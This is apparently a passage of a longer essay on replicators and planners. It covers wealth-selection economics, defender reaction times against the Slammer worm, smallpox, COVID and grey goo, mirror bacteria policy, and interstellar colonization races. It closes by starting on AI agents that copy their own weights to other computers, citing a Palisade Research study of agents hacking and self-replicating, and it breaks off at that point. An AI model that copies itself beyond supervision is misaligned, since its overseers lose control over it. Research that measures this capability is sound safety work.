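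A simple replicator consumes nothing for pleasure, so it can be treated as the limiting case where $\beta$ is 1. An optimizer with perfect beliefs then has the higher index only if $\ln\beta$ is greater than minus the replicator's error. To outcompete a replicator whose fixed behaviour amounts to an error of 0.02, the optimizer can consume at most about 2% of its wealth per period, compared with up to 20% against the lineage that builds 80% wet types. If the replicator's behaviour suits its surroundings perfectly, its error is zero, and an impatient optimizer loses however well it forecasts.

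The comparison leaves out theft and violence, since traders in the model exchange goods only when both sides agree.

### Rules that happen to be right

A trader can win such a contest without reasoning. Blume and Easley describe their earlier result that the market selects among saving and investment rules by how fast each rule makes a trader's share of wealth grow, on a logarithmic scale. If one trader's rule is the best by this measure, that trader ends up with all the wealth, whether the rule came from calculation or habit. Rational traders can even lose to traders whose rules are inconsistent with rationality, because a rational trader doesn't necessarily want the fastest possible growth.

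Having to learn is a disadvantage even if learning uses no energy. Among traders who are equally patient and who all consider the truth possible, those who have to estimate more unknown quantities learn more slowly, and Blume and Easley report that learning more slowly is enough to drive them out. Suppose one trader is certain from the start that a coin is fair, while another begins by thinking every possible bias equally likely. If they start with equal wealth and have logarithmic utility, the first trader has about 8 times the second's wealth after 100 flips that land heads and tails equally often, and about 80 times after 10,000.

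But if the first trader is certain that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the learner falls behind at first and catches up after about 100 flips, after which its lead grows exponentially. A replicator with built-in behaviour is like the trader who never learns. A learner gains on it only if conditions differ from those that shaped the replicator and the learner survives the initial period when it is behind.

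### When nobody can bet against a mistake

Accurate beliefs may not protect a trader in an incomplete market. Blume and Easley give an example in which two equally patient traders buy the same asset from a third. Each period, the asset returns twice the amount invested. One buyer knows this, while the other wrongly expects three times the amount. Given their preferences, the accurate buyer saves a quarter of his wealth each period and the optimist saves three-eighths. Both receive the true return, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate buyer's grows by half each period. By the tenth period, the accurate buyer has about 2.5% of their combined wealth.

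In a complete market he could have bet on the return being twofold, and losses on such bets would eventually have ruined the optimist. Here no such bet exists, so the mistake only makes the optimist save more. Pessimists can benefit in the same way. Blume and Easley note in an earlier version of the work, *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2002), that expecting a bad return leads some people to save more and others to save less, so neither optimism nor pessimism has a general advantage.

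A contest with a simple replicator, such as a bacterium, resembles an incomplete market because the optimizer can't make bets with its rival. It may know that the rival will starve next year but have no one to bet against. It can make something like a bet by storing food before the shortage, if storage is possible and the replicator can't reach the store. Otherwise the replicator may do better than the optimizer just because it always reinvests everything, as an extreme optimist would.

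Even in a complete market, selection for correct beliefs can fail when the economy grows. *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) lists consumption that grows too quickly among the reasons. With growth, a trader's willingness to wait also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as the trader gets richer. Suppose two traders have a discount factor of 0.96 in an economy that grows by about 5% per period. One has perfect beliefs and logarithmic utility. The other has a belief error of 0.02 and square-root utility, so extra consumption loses value more slowly for that trader. According to the formula in the 2008 survey, this difference in utility adds 0.025 to the second trader's index, which more than offsets the error. The theorem that favours accurate beliefs therefore applies best after expansion has slowed, and an accurate optimizer could lose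 its lead while there is still room to grow.

The number of competitors may also matter. The economist J. Bradford DeLong and colleagues argued that reckless traders could survive as a group, because a lucky few would become rich enough to offset the others' losses. Blume and Easley replied that this depends on having infinitely many traders. Suppose a million gamblers each bet everything on a separate coin flip every round, with a 60% chance of doubling their money and a 40% chance of losing it all. After ten rounds, about 6,000 gamblers still have money, and together they hold about six times what the million started with. After 40 rounds, almost certainly nobody has any left. But Massari found in *Market selection in large economies* (2019) that when traders are so numerous that each one is negligible, attitudes to risk affect which groups survive, partly by changing how much they save.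 In such markets, selection can also work against correct beliefs.

A finite population of replicators can avoid the gamblers' fate because each winner becomes two replicators whose later risks are independent. A million replicators that each double with a probability of 60% and otherwise die would grow by about 20% a round for as long as they had food. A single careful investor facing the same odds does best in the long run by staking a fifth of its wealth each round, and grows by only 2% a round. To match the replicators, an optimizer would have to divide its resources among many ventures with independent risks. If the replicators all share one risk, such as a drought, copying doesn't protect them, and the population has a 40% chance of dying out in the first round.

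## Whether an intelligent agent can react before a fast replicator has spread

An optimizer can store food, wall it off or kill its rival's cells, but each of these takes time to plan and carry out. A fast replicator may have spread everywhere before the optimizer is ready.

### How long the defender has

If $N$ copies double every $T$ and there is room for $K$, they fill the space after a time of

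$$T \log_2 \frac{K}{N}$$

A defender has to detect the replicator, devise a response and deploy it. If the defender first notices the replicator when there are $N_d$ copies, it can finish before the space is full only if

$$t_{\text{devise}} + t_{\text{deploy}} < T \log_2 \frac{K}{N_d}$$

Suppose a replicator doubles once a day and has room for a billion copies. A defender who notices it at a million copies has ten days before it reaches that limit, and one who notices it at a thousand copies has twenty. Sensors that are a thousand times more sensitive therefore give the defender only ten more days. If the replicator doubled every minute, like Krueger's goo, they would give the defender only ten more minutes.

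The formula predicts slightly too much growth near the end, because more and more copies land in places already full. If copies try places at random, growth follows an S-shaped *logistic* curve. Starting from one copy, filling 90% of the places takes about 3.2 doubling times longer than the formula gives.

An intelligent agent that doesn't react before the replicator has spread everywhere may survive. If it does, it can still respond, and may have years to do so.

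### The Slammer worm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes one that spread across the internet on 25 January 2003. Slammer was 376 bytes long and did little except send copies of itself to random internet addresses. A copy infected the machine it reached if that machine ran certain Microsoft database software with an unrepaired flaw.

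In the early minutes, each infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second. There are about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and at least 75,000 belonged to vulnerable machines, so roughly one try in 57,000 succeeded. At that rate, the number of infected machines doubles about every 10 seconds. The researchers' first report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), gives a doubling time of 8.5 seconds.

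Starting from one machine, the formula predicts that Slammer would fill all 75,000 in

$$8.5 \times \log_2 75{,}000 \approx 138 \text{ seconds}$$

On the logistic curve, the worm would infect 90% of vulnerable machines in 165 seconds. It actually reached its full scanning rate after about three minutes and had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten. Moore and colleagues found that the curve fitted the early data extremely well, until the worm's own traffic clogged the network and slowed its spread.

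Network operators responded quickly by human standards. Within an hour, many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic, which was easy to recognise and used a port that little else needed. The blocking eased congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. Even a defender who noticed the thousandth infection would have had only 53 seconds to stop the rest.

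An earlier worm, Code Red, doubled every 37 minutes and infected more than 359,000 machines on a single day in 2001. By the same formula, a defender who noticed its thousandth infection had about five hours to react. Code Red still spread widely, so defenders don't always act even when they have enough time.

The best defence against Slammer was a patch that Microsoft had released about six months before the worm appeared. Machines with the patch were immune however fast the worm spread. Owners of infected machines could remove the worm by restarting them, since it was stored only in memory, and then install the patch to prevent reinfection.

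Slammer therefore infected nearly every vulnerable machine before people could react, but it couldn't keep them infected. It carried no destructive instructions, although its traffic disabled cash machines and caused airlines to cancel flights. It also couldn't change itself to get past the filters or correct its author's mistakes in the code that picked addresses. Those mistakes made each copy skip large parts of the internet.

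Moore and colleagues warn that if the worm had stopped spreading after ten minutes, people might have taken hours or days to identify the attack. They conclude that system administrators can't react to threats this fast, so defences have to work automatically. An automatic filter doesn't plan any more than a worm does, so the planning happens beforehand, when someone designs it.

### Why people could eradicate smallpox

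Smallpox had spread across most of the world centuries before humans had a good defence against it. It killed around three in ten of the people it infected, but most people survived, and in 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner showed that infection with cowpox, a milder relative, could protect against it. The World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up a worldwide eradication campaign in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

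Several features of the virus made this possible. Smallpox had no animal host it could return from, and people who recovered didn't go on carrying it. Most patients had an unmistakable rash, and they were rarely infectious before they felt ill, so health workers could find them. The virus also spread slowly. If each patient infects five others and the next round of cases appears two weeks later, cases double about every six days.

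The smallpox vaccine could work even after a person had been exposed to the virus. Symptoms usually took about 12 days to appear, and vaccination within three or four days of exposure generally prevented the disease or made it milder. Immunity lasted for years, and no strain that could evade the vaccine emerged in nearly two centuries of use.

In 1966 the American doctor William Foege had too little smallpox vaccine to protect everyone in eastern Nigeria, so his team looked for patients and vaccinated the people around them, a method called *ring vaccination*. If each patient would otherwise infect five people, a mass campaign has to protect more than 80% of the population to make the disease die out. Ring vaccination can achieve the same by protecting more than 80% of the people each patient would have infected, so most of the country needs no vaccine.

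Suppose health workers protect 90% of those people, so that each patient infects 0.5 others instead of five. An outbreak of 100 cases then leads to 50 new cases, then 25, and the number of new cases falls below one after seven rounds, or about 14 weeks. Any replicator declines exponentially, just as it grew, once each copy produces fewer than one successor on average.

Laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold samples of the smallpox virus. Humans have therefore not quite eliminated it, but they control whether it multiplies.

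### Viruses and bacteria that adapt

SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, lacks most of the features that made it possible to eradicate smallpox. People can pass it on before they have symptoms or without ever having any, and it infects animals such as deer and mink. The related virus that caused the SARS outbreak of 2003 spread mainly from people who were clearly ill. Health workers stopped that outbreak at about 8,000 known cases by isolating patients and tracing their contacts, without a vaccine.

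If SARS-CoV-2 had kept doubling every five days from a single case, it would have needed 33 doublings, or five and a half months, to reach everyone on Earth. Scientists published its genome in January 2020, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine within about two days. Testing and manufacturing it took most of the rest of the year. By then the virus would have had time to infect everyone if people hadn't slowed it by keeping apart. Tripling the doubling time to 15 days would extend the time needed to reach everyone to 16 months.

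Greater intelligence might have helped little once the outbreak had begun. Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved only two days of this timetable's roughly 11 months. A more intelligent agent might have shortened the trials by predicting their results, or prepared factories before the outbreak, but it would still have had to make and deliver billions of doses.

The virus also kept changing. The Omicron variant appeared in November 2021 and could infect many people who had been vaccinated or had recovered from earlier variants. Britain approved a vaccine adapted to the first form of Omicron in August 2022, but a later form had already replaced that one. Vaccines continued to prevent many deaths, but they did not give people control over whether the virus spread.

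Bacteria can also evolve resistance to antibiotics faster than chemists develop new ones. Doctors began using penicillin widely in the 1940s, and by the end of the decade a London hospital found that most of its *Staphylococcus aureus* infections were resistant. Developing a new antibiotic often takes ten years or more. If resistance to each drug becomes common within five years, chemists fall further behind with every drug, even if each one works perfectly when it is new.

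A planner therefore has to keep up with the replicator's adaptation as well as its growth. The smallpox campaign could take decades because the vaccine kept working throughout.

### Nanomachines that would give off heat

Krueger's goo doesn't exist, but in 2000 Freitas tried to work out how quickly something like it could consume all living things and whether anyone would notice in time. He thought the smallest plausible machine might copy itself in about 100 seconds. At that rate, a single machine would need about 109 doublings, or about three hours, to convert the carbon in all living things into machines.

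Heat makes this timetable unrealistic. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules. A kilogram of machines that copied themselves every 100 seconds would therefore give off a megawatt, and a large swarm would soon overheat or burn the material it fed on. To keep global warming to about 4°C, which Freitas considered close to the limit for immediate detection at the time, the swarm would have to take about 20 months to spread. A faster swarm would be hotter and easier to detect.

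In one of his examples, the swarm grows at full speed until its heat has raised the Earth's average surface temperature to 27°C, then slows to stay at that temperature. By his figures, a single machine would become 50 million tonnes of machines in less than three hours, which is only 0.001% of the mass of living things. The remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months.

A doubling time measured at the start can therefore make the whole process look much faster than it is. But seven months may also overstate the defenders' chances, because they would already face 50 million tonnes of machines, and any machine that survived in a place with food could start replicating again.

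The result depends heavily on how much energy the machines waste. Freitas cites Drexler's suggestion that machines could theoretically release only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram. With the same 4°C of warming, these machines could finish their last doubling in about 14 hours instead of 19 months. Freitas thought such efficiency was unlikely for early machines, particularly ones that had to digest many kinds of living tissue, and he knew of no design that could achieve it.

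Defenders would have much less time against machines that floated in the air, fed on its gases and used sunlight for energy. In Freitas's example, the swarm takes 1.85 days to block 1% of sunlight, about the smallest drop that instruments of the time could detect. It blocks nearly all sunlight about three and a half hours later. A sensor that detected the swarm at a millionth of its size at the 1% point would extend the warning to only 14 hours. Once the swarm blocks nearly all sunlight, the machines shade each other, so it stops growing exponentially and takes another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air.

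Freitas proposed clearing replicators from the air with defensive machines that carry nets and don't copy themselves. Launching about 88 kg of these machines from each of a million sites could sweep the atmosphere once in 24 hours. This would be too slow to keep the sky clear, but fast enough to catch up once the replicators' growth had slowed.

He also gave a rule for how many defenders it takes to hold a swarm steady. If a defender destroys a machine in time $t_d$ and a machine copies itself in time $\tau$, the mass of defenders must be at least

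$$M_{\text{defenders}} = \frac{t_d}{\tau} M_{\text{swarm}}$$

A defender that can destroy a replicator in one second can hold off a swarm 100 times its own mass if the replicators take 100 seconds to copy themselves. Freitas pointed out that defenders have an advantage because destroying a complicated machine usually takes less energy and time than building one. Defenders can also put all their effort into attacking, while the swarm has to spend some of its effort on copying itself.

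For any of this to work, people must build the defenders and sensors before the swarm appears. Freitas called for constant monitoring, a long-term research programme on defences, and a moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves. Freitas and Merkle later wrote that effective defences should be feasible but would take significant effort. They opposed a ban on all nanotechnology research because they expected it to fail and to slow responsible researchers most.

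Drexler raised the alarm about self-replicating machines in 1986, but by 2004 he thought there was no need to build anything that could run out of control. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix argued that systems that don't copy themselves would be a simpler and more efficient way to make things molecule by molecule. Drexler (2004) explained this argument in *You have been 'grey gooed'*. He also complained that fears of grey goo had distracted people from more serious issues, including strategic competition over the technology.

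If Phoenix and Drexler are right, manufacturers have no reason to build a free-living replicator, which makes an accident much less likely. Someone could still build one on purpose, so their argument reduces but doesn't remove the need for Freitas's defences.

### Mirror bacteria

People have done best against replicators when they had plenty of time, had prepared a defence or faced a replicator that couldn't adapt. They might have none of these advantages against mirror bacteria.

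Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Evolution can't turn an ordinary bacterium into one, because it would have to reverse all these molecules at once, but scientists might eventually be able to make one.

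Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. The 38 authors include researchers who had hoped to create them, and most of the group at first doubted that the danger was serious. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that Katarzyna Adamala had worked towards making mirror cells.

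The main worry about mirror bacteria is that existing defences depend on the shapes of molecules. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin or the lining of the gut, and the immune system usually clears them. It might not recognise mirror bacteria well enough to clear them, so they could multiply inside people, other animals and plants. Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror ones, and many microscopic predators might be unable to eat them.

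Mirror bacteria would also have a disadvantage, because much of the food that ordinary bacteria eat has the wrong handedness for them. But Adamala and colleagues think mirror bacteria could still grow, because there is enough food without handedness in nature and inside possible hosts.

The formula for the least food a type can live on, $R^* = KD/(m-D)$, shows how a slow grower could still win. In a made-up example, an ordinary bacterium has a maximum growth rate of 1.0 per day and loses 0.5 per day, mostly to viruses and predators. A mirror bacterium has a maximum rate of 0.3 and loses 0.1. If both have $K = 10$ and depend on the same food, the ordinary one needs a food level of 10 and the mirror one needs 5. The mirror bacterium wins, although it grows less than a third as fast on plentiful food. It could lose if it grew more slowly or had more enemies than expected.

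Slow growth would give people time to respond, but perhaps not enough. A mirror bacterium that doubled once a week would take about a year and a half to produce $10^{24}$ cells from one. Adamala and colleagues expect that mirror antibiotics and resistant crops could protect some people and places. They doubt that anyone could spread such defences through every ecosystem, especially as the bacteria would also be evolving into new types. Evolution or human tampering could remove built-in safeguards, such as dependence on a nutrient found only in laboratories.

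Nobody has observed how a mirror bacterium behaves, and Adamala and colleagues say only that they can't rule out deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species. The main scientific doubt is whether these bacteria would infect hosts easily. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a 2026 Russian-language article on kz24.news, reports that British government advisers noted that reversed molecules might help a bacterium avoid the immune system but also make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells. Adamala and colleagues argue that mirror bacteria might not need specialised ways of infecting cells if the immune response were weak enough.

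There is less disagreement about whether to build mirror cells. Wain-Hobson, in *More tedium to call out*, quotes a June 2026 paper by Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall which concludes that the risks far outweigh any benefits. Individual mirror molecules could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without living mirror cells. People can have most of the benefits without building the replicator, much as Phoenix and Drexler argued about nanotechnology. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* calls for companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, while still allowing work on useful mirror molecules.

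Scientists still have time to agree on limits. Two of the 2024 authors wrote in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria could be possible within 10 to 30 years. But the research organisation RAND concluded in 2026 that waiting for a warning would be a mistake. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND reasoned that there are few reliable early signs and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. In the reaction-time formula, this means a defender might have no workable response even at $N_d = 1$.

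The United States has already acted on part of this advice. On 20 July, the White House science office approved a new policy on dangerous biological research, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* reports that the policy explicitly includes creating mirror organisms in its definition of such research. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that the policy is due to take effect in mid-November, and describes concerns that its wider restrictions could weaken preparation for natural outbreaks.

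The policy ends federal funding, so it doesn't by itself stop a laboratory that has other funding or operates in another country. RAND therefore recommends that the United States work with other scientific powers, especially China. RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* cites American and Soviet cooperation against smallpox as a precedent. Preventing mirror life could be harder in one respect, because health workers could try again in a country where the smallpox campaign failed, but there might be no chance to try again after a single laboratory created and released a viable mirror bacterium.

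## Races to settle empty territory

In a race for empty territory, whoever arrives first may keep it permanently, whereas a defender who reacts late to a spreading replicator can sometimes reverse the losses, as health workers did with smallpox. Writers on this question usually imagine a race to other stars, which hold enormous unclaimed resources and can't be reached faster than light. An optimizer that stops to think before setting out could find every star already taken when it arrives.

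### Selection at the front

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled a wave of colonists spreading outwards. A "seed" lands at an unoccupied star and grows into a colony, which then launches new seeds. Nobody enforces property rights, so each star goes to whoever lands first. A colony chooses how long to grow before launching, how many seeds to launch, how far and how fast to send them, and how well to protect them from damage on the way.

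A colony that waits longer can launch more seeds, but it launches them later. Seeds that fly farther cover more ground, but fewer survive. If a colony has resources $R$ available for seeds, each seed uses up $C$, and $A$ seeds must set out for one to arrive, the expected number of arrivals is

$$G = \frac{R}{C A}$$

The front moves at $x/T$, where $x is the length of each hop and $T$ is the time between successive landings. Hanson shows that the leading colonists end up with the choices that maximize $x/T$ while keeping $G$ at 1. If more than one seed per colony survived on average, some colonies could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther, and their descendants would pull ahead without dying out.

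In a made-up example, half of all seeds are lost every 10 light-years, the rest fly at half the speed of light, and each landing takes 20 years. A colony's growth slows with age, so its choices look like this:

| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Hop that one seed survives (light-years) | Years per hop | Speed of the front (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32 | 50 | 170 | 0.29 |
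| 100 | 1,024 | 100 | 320 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 4,096 | 120 | 460 | 0.26 |

Colonies that wait 100 years take the lead, although they lose 1,023 of every 1,024 seeds. After 10,000 years they are about 180 light-years ahead of those that wait 50 years and 520 ahead of those that wait 200.

When seeds face a constant risk per light-year, Hanson finds that the leading colonists wait to launch until their growth starts to slow. But they can't stay much longer, or use resources on anything that doesn't help them advance, if they are to keep their lead. *The Great Filter*, an essay on why humans see no sign of aliens, similarly predicts that colonists who travel too slowly or linger too long will become outnumbered.

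Replicators at the front also benefit from putting a lot of resources into each seed. In the example, a shield that halved the rate of loss would let 32 seeds achieve what would otherwise take 1,024, so it would be worthwhile even if each seed used nearly 32 times as many resources.

The colonists in Hanson's (2008) *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* plan ahead, but selection acts only on what they do, so a simple replicator with the right habits would keep up until conditions changed. For example, Hanson expects colonists near the edge of the galaxy to build up resources because there are fewer places to stop beyond it. An optimizer could foresee that gap and prepare, but a simple replicator whose ancestors had only crossed the short gaps between stars would have had no chance to evolve that response.

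### What the wave leaves behind

Hanson compared the wave of colonization to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists use whatever supports rapid growth and move on. Those who fall behind try to catch up instead of settling down, because they have inherited their ancestors' preferences. Most of the region behind the front would be quiet, with abandoned colonies and large amounts of unused matter and starlight.

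The paper's title suggests that the race burns most of what everyone could have shared, but Hanson didn't estimate how much. A commenter later pointed out online that the loss could be less than a millionth of the total. For example, colonists might use most of the starlight emitted during the race, but that light is a tiny fraction of what the stars will emit over their lifetimes.

In the 2008 version, Hanson thought it likely that some colonists would stay behind. A colony could leave them a tiny share of its resources and still keep up in the race for a long time, and their descendants would soon fill the region. An optimizer with another goal could therefore secure a lot of territory by giving up a little speed early on. Hanson presented the model tentatively, giving his assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years.

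Selection also needs many generations to work in this model. A journey of 50,000 light-years takes 500 generations if ships hop 100 light-years at a time, but only two if they can hop 25,000, which leaves selection almost no time to act. Hanson assumes that ships can't reliably make extremely long trips, but Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilization spanning many stars could travel between galaxies fairly easily.

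### Leaving later and overtaking

Suppose a simple replicator leaves a star at 50% of the speed of light. An optimizer spends 100 years designing a better ship, then leaves the same star at 55%. The replicator is 50 light-years ahead by then, but the optimizer gains 0.05 light-years on it every year. It catches up after 1,000 years of flight, 550 light-years from the star.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, gives the general rule. With speeds $v_1$ and $v_2$ as fractions of light speed, a delay of $d$ years is worthwhile for a trip of $L$ light-years if

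$$L\left(\frac{1}{v_1} - \frac{1}{v_2}\right) > d$$

The replicator still reaches everything within 550 light-years first. If stars were evenly spread, that would be only a thousandth of the stars within 5,500 light-years. But to reach the rest, the optimizer has to fly past the occupied stars without stopping. If its ships need fuel every 50 light-years and the replicator won't let them land, it never gets out of the occupied region.

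Overtaking becomes much harder near the maximum speed. If the replicator travels at 0.99 of light speed and the optimizer at 0.999, the optimizer needs about 11,000 light-years to make up a 100-year delay. If the speeds are 0.999 and 0.9999, it needs about 111,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Milky Way. If both travel at the same maximum speed, the replicator reaches every star first.

Over longer distances, even a tiny gain in speed can justify waiting. Sandberg calculates that on a trip of a billion light-years, a gain of about a billionth of light speed justifies a one-year delay. By the same rule, a gain of a ten-millionth justifies waiting a century. Thinking before launching is therefore a good strategy while ships can still improve, but a very bad one when they can't.

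A head start also matters less if the rivals begin in different places. Suppose both travel at almost the speed of light from stars 1,000 light-years apart, and the optimizer leaves 100 years later. It still reaches about 45% of distant stars first, because it starts closer to them. If the two stars were less than about 100 light-years apart, it would reach none of the distant stars first.

An optimizer can also gain by choosing a better route. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light-years away and arrives after about 240 years. A weaker group heading straight there would need about 360 years, but it can arrive after 214 if it first gathers resources from nearby stars and uses them for a faster launch. It has to gather for at least 7 years but no more than 40.

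Sandberg calls the stronger group's choice a major strategic mistake, since it could have claimed the nearby stars too. A simple replicator might make the same mistake every time, or it might settle nearby stars first by habit and avoid the mistake without calculating anything.

The overtaking distances follow from arithmetic and the speed-of-light limit. How much faster a century of thought would make a ship is a guess.

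### Agents that want only to expand

Hanson's front gradually selects for agents that put everything into expansion. Pure expanders, which Joe Carlsmith calls "locusts", want this from the start.

Carlsmith worries that burning a galaxy's resources might let an agent reach the next galaxy slightly faster, perhaps by 1%. A pure expander has no other use for the galaxy, but a paperclip maximizer wouldn't want to burn it because it needs it for paperclips. The maximizer can keep up by copying the expander, but then it burns the material it was racing to get.

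A commenter in an online discussion illustrated the problem with a simple game. Two players each own half of a galaxy. They can burn any part of it to compete for a second galaxy, which they divide in proportion to how much each has burned. If both want to end up with as much as possible, each burns half of what it owns and finishes with 0.75 galaxies. If they had agreed to share the second galaxy without racing, each would have had one galaxy.

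If one player is a pure expander that burns everything it has, the other player's best response is to burn about 0.21 galaxies, which leaves it with 0.59 in total. If it instead steals the expander's strategy by copying it exactly, it wins half of the second galaxy but has nothing left of the first, so it ends up with only 0.5.

Two paperclip maximizers could avoid this waste by making a deal, if they could trust each other to keep it. Carlsmith thinks a pure expander would refuse because it wants to burn resources, and he compares bargaining with one to cooperating with a leopard. He may be too pessimistic about expanders that want to consume as much as possible in total, however slowly, since they might accept a larger territory in exchange for not racing. An expander that valued speed itself would have no reason to accept.

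The expander in this game doesn't need to be intelligent, because the outcome depends only on how much it burns. Carlsmith told a listener who asked about this that a real expander would need spaceships. A replicator could copy a ship that someone else had designed, but it is unknown whether it could keep copying the ship at unfamiliar stars.

Carlsmith said that he wasn't an expert on the physics of space colonization and that nobody knows whether burning resources would give an expander an advantage. That advantage is an assumption of the game.

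### How much speed resources can buy

Relativity makes each gain in speed use more energy than the last. In Sandberg's model, a civilization can turn matter into energy with no waste. The total mass it uses per kilogram of ship, including the ship itself, is

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-(v/c)^2}}$$

where $v$ is the ship's speed and $c$ is the speed of light. A kilogram of ship uses 2 kg in total at 0.866 of light speed, 10 kg at 0.995 and 100 kg at 0.99995. On a trip of 100,000 light-years, going from 2 kg to 10 saves about 15,000 years. Going from 10 kg to 100 saves only another 500.

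Those 500 years could still decide who gets a star. But an extra 90 kg per kilogram of ship is almost nothing compared with the mass of a star, so both sides could burn that much and still keep most of what they own.

Fuel, gas and dust would also limit the ships' speed. A ship has to carry fuel for braking, so even with a perfect engine, its mass at launch must be 3.7 times that of its payload to travel at 0.866 of light speed, and about 20 times at 0.995. The thin gas between stars would hit each square metre of the ship's front with about 46 kilowatts of radiation at the lower speed and much more at the higher one. Dust could destroy the ship. Once every ship travels as fast as it can survive, extra energy gives no further advantage in the race.

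Sandberg calculates that the mass of one solar system could be used to send over 500 billion tonnes of probes to each of the $10^{15}$ stars in a supercluster, a large group of galaxies, at about 96% of the speed of light. He concludes that a race would use only a very small share of the resources it made available.

He makes an exception for rivals that have reached the speed limit and keep sending more probes as "lottery tickets", hoping that one arrives first. This resembles the two-galaxy game, in which burning more always wins a larger share. The commenter who noticed that Hanson hadn't estimated the waste used to think Hanson was probably right, but now sees about a 30% chance that an uncoordinated race would waste most of the galaxy's resources.

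The energy a probe needs rises with its speed, which is well-established physics. The perfect engines are an assumption about future technology, and the number of probes that rivals would send is a guess about their behaviour. Sandberg also warns that groups may be unable to enforce agreements over such distances. If resources are valuable mostly for their use in the far future, early conflict could still waste a great deal.

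### What another goal adds to a ship

Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, argued that a civilization could value something other than expansion and still expand almost as fast. He imagined a race between pure expanders and a civilization that wants to fill the universe with happy people. The civilization that values happiness can expand at nearly full speed until it reaches the most distant galaxies it can, and only then start using resources to make people happy.

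In the meantime, its ships have to carry a record of the goal. Shulman expected any interstellar probe to need an AI, star maps and a huge library of technical information. Instructions about what to do after the race might add a billionth to this data, and the data might be a small part of the ship's mass. He suggested that carrying the instructions could slow the ship by a trillionth. After the pure expanders had travelled 10 billion light-years, the other civilization would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, far less than the differences that chance would produce.

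If space were limitless and full of reachable stars, even this delay would eventually matter, because the faster civilization would get around the slower one and take nearly everything beyond. But the universe's expansion is accelerating, so distant galaxies are moving out of reach. Sandberg puts the farthest distance a ship could ever cover at about 15 billion light-years. A civilization would also have less reason to burn resources as the territory fills up, since ships from the last galaxies would have nowhere left to go.

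The limit on reachable galaxies comes from astronomy, while the billionth and the trillionth are rough guesses. One reader agreed with the argument but noted that it takes a lot of foresight and self-control to race as hard as everyone else and then stop. Another replied that it should be easier to program patience into a probe than to find it in a human.

Shulman's comparison assumes that both sides carry a mind. A simple replicator might not need one, in which case the intelligent agent's ship would have the mind's entire mass as overhead. If a mind made a ship 10% heavier and the launch energy stayed the same, a ship that would have travelled at 0.5 of light speed would travel at 0.48 instead. A ship at 0.963 would drop only to 0.957. A mind therefore reduces speed less at very high speeds, but overtaking is also harder there. If Shulman is right that any working probe needs an AI, the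 replicator can't avoid this overhead either.

### Whether settled stars are safe

All these arguments assume that the first settlers can keep what they claim. Hanson argues that travel between stars uses so many resources that an invader would use up more in conquering even a moderately developed star than it could gain. Sandberg adds that the owners could threaten to destroy their resources if anyone invaded. This threat would deter an invader that weighs gains and losses but not a simple replicator, though carrying it out would leave the replicator with no resources to consume.

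Pure expanders are less dangerous if defence is easy, because a slower agent can then keep whatever it reaches first. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave perhaps an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, since an attacker has to cross enormous distances and a defender needs only a small share of its resources to resist. The commenter therefore estimated that doing nothing about pure expanders would lose about 20% of the future's value.

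Carlsmith was surprised by how confident people are about this. If attackers have the advantage, an agent may need to keep building weapons as long as its neighbour is an expander, and the expander would readily join an arms race.

The commenter also gave reasons for doubt. The most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge an attack. Someone might also be able to trigger *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical shift of empty space to a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The commenter put the chance that someone could trigger it at around 40%. These percentages are personal judgements, and there has been no known war between stars to check them against.

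The distances make invasion slow and energy-intensive, but that doesn't show that every settler could resist it. Hanson's defenders are capable colonists who can watch for attackers and respond to them, whereas a simple replicator might have only the defences it arrived with. An optimizer that lost the race could study those defences from a distance and design something to get past them. It might therefore be able to take stars from a simple replicator, though it could never take them from another optimizer.

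## AI agents that copy themselves, and whether natural selection would act on them

A planner that runs as software can copy itself, together with everything it has learned, so one agent could be both a planner and a self-replicator. If such agents spread without supervision, natural selection might act on the copies. An intelligent agent could then outcompete every simple replicator, and its goal could still die out among its descendants.

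### From 6% to 81%

An AI model consists mostly of *weights*, the billions of numbers that its makers adjust in training. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested whether AI agents could break into another computer, install a model's weights there and get the copy running.

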